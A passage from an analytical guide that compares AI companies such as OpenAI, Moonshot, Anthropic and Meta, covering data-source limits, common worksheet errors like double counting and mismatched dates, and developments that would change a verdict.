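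Epoch AI's company database is more useful here because it has no overall score or weights. But it covers only 11 companies, leaves out Alibaba for lack of data, and has no field for military ties or for how much customers would lose by switching. Epoch AI warns against treating individual figures as completely reliable, since most come from press reports and companies sometimes make false claims. It also cautions that staff counts for Google's AI division and for the whole of OpenAI aren't directly comparable.

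### Common errors

- Counting one strength twice. Subscribers raise both the number of users and revenue. OpenAI says that more than 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. If they paid an average of $15 a month, they would supply $18 billion a year, over a third of its September run rate. A worksheet that gives full weight to total revenue and to users counts that group on both lines. Sales to businesses alone would be a better entry on the business line, where a developer publishes them.
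- Mixing dates. Moonshot's recurring revenue in June, divided by OpenAI's run rate in September, gives 0.006 instead of 0.02. Someone who also used the uncorrected $70 billion would get 0.004.
- Comparing a laboratory with a state. China's total of perhaps 2 million H100e is a poor guide to Moonshot's compute, because other companies hold most of those chips.
- Reading announced capacity as working capacity. Rijo puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute at $895.4 billion. At its spending rate in the third quarter, that is more than 22 years' worth. OpenAI and Nvidia announced plans in 2025 for at least 10 gigawatts of data centres, about five times what OpenAI had running at the end of that year. Epoch AI now lists Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment as probably cancelled or on hold.

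### Observations that should change a verdict

The most important figure missing from the first comparison is Moonshot's spending on compute, which the company may disclose in its public prospectus. It has filed confidentially and hopes to list in Hong Kong early in 2027. If it spends several billion dollars a year on compute, it is much closer to OpenAI than its revenue suggests.

Cloud deals could change the comparison even if Moonshot gets no more chips of its own. China Money Network reported in September that Moonshot was discussing revenue sharing with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which would host Kimi. A signed agreement should raise Moonshot's revenue but not its control over the hosted copies of Kimi, and the US government could still object.

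A fall in use would be harder to interpret. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI’s IPO needs a new story after Kimi K3* notes that K3 briefly entered OpenRouter's ten most-used models and then dropped out, while six other Chinese models were on the list. KrASIA cautions that this may not mean users rejected K3. If K3 stayed off the list after Moonshot had added plenty of chips, weak demand would become the more likely explanation.

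For Anthropic and Meta, the first thing to watch is whether Meta's best model ties with Claude on an outside evaluator's private test. A tie would remove Anthropic's clearest advantage, but Meta would still have to win business customers. If Meta disclosed sales of several billion dollars a quarter from its models, that would show it had won them. A verdict in Anthropic's favour should also weaken if one of Anthropic's five largest customers left, or if Amazon or Google stopped renewing Anthropic's chip contracts while their own models were about as good as Claude.
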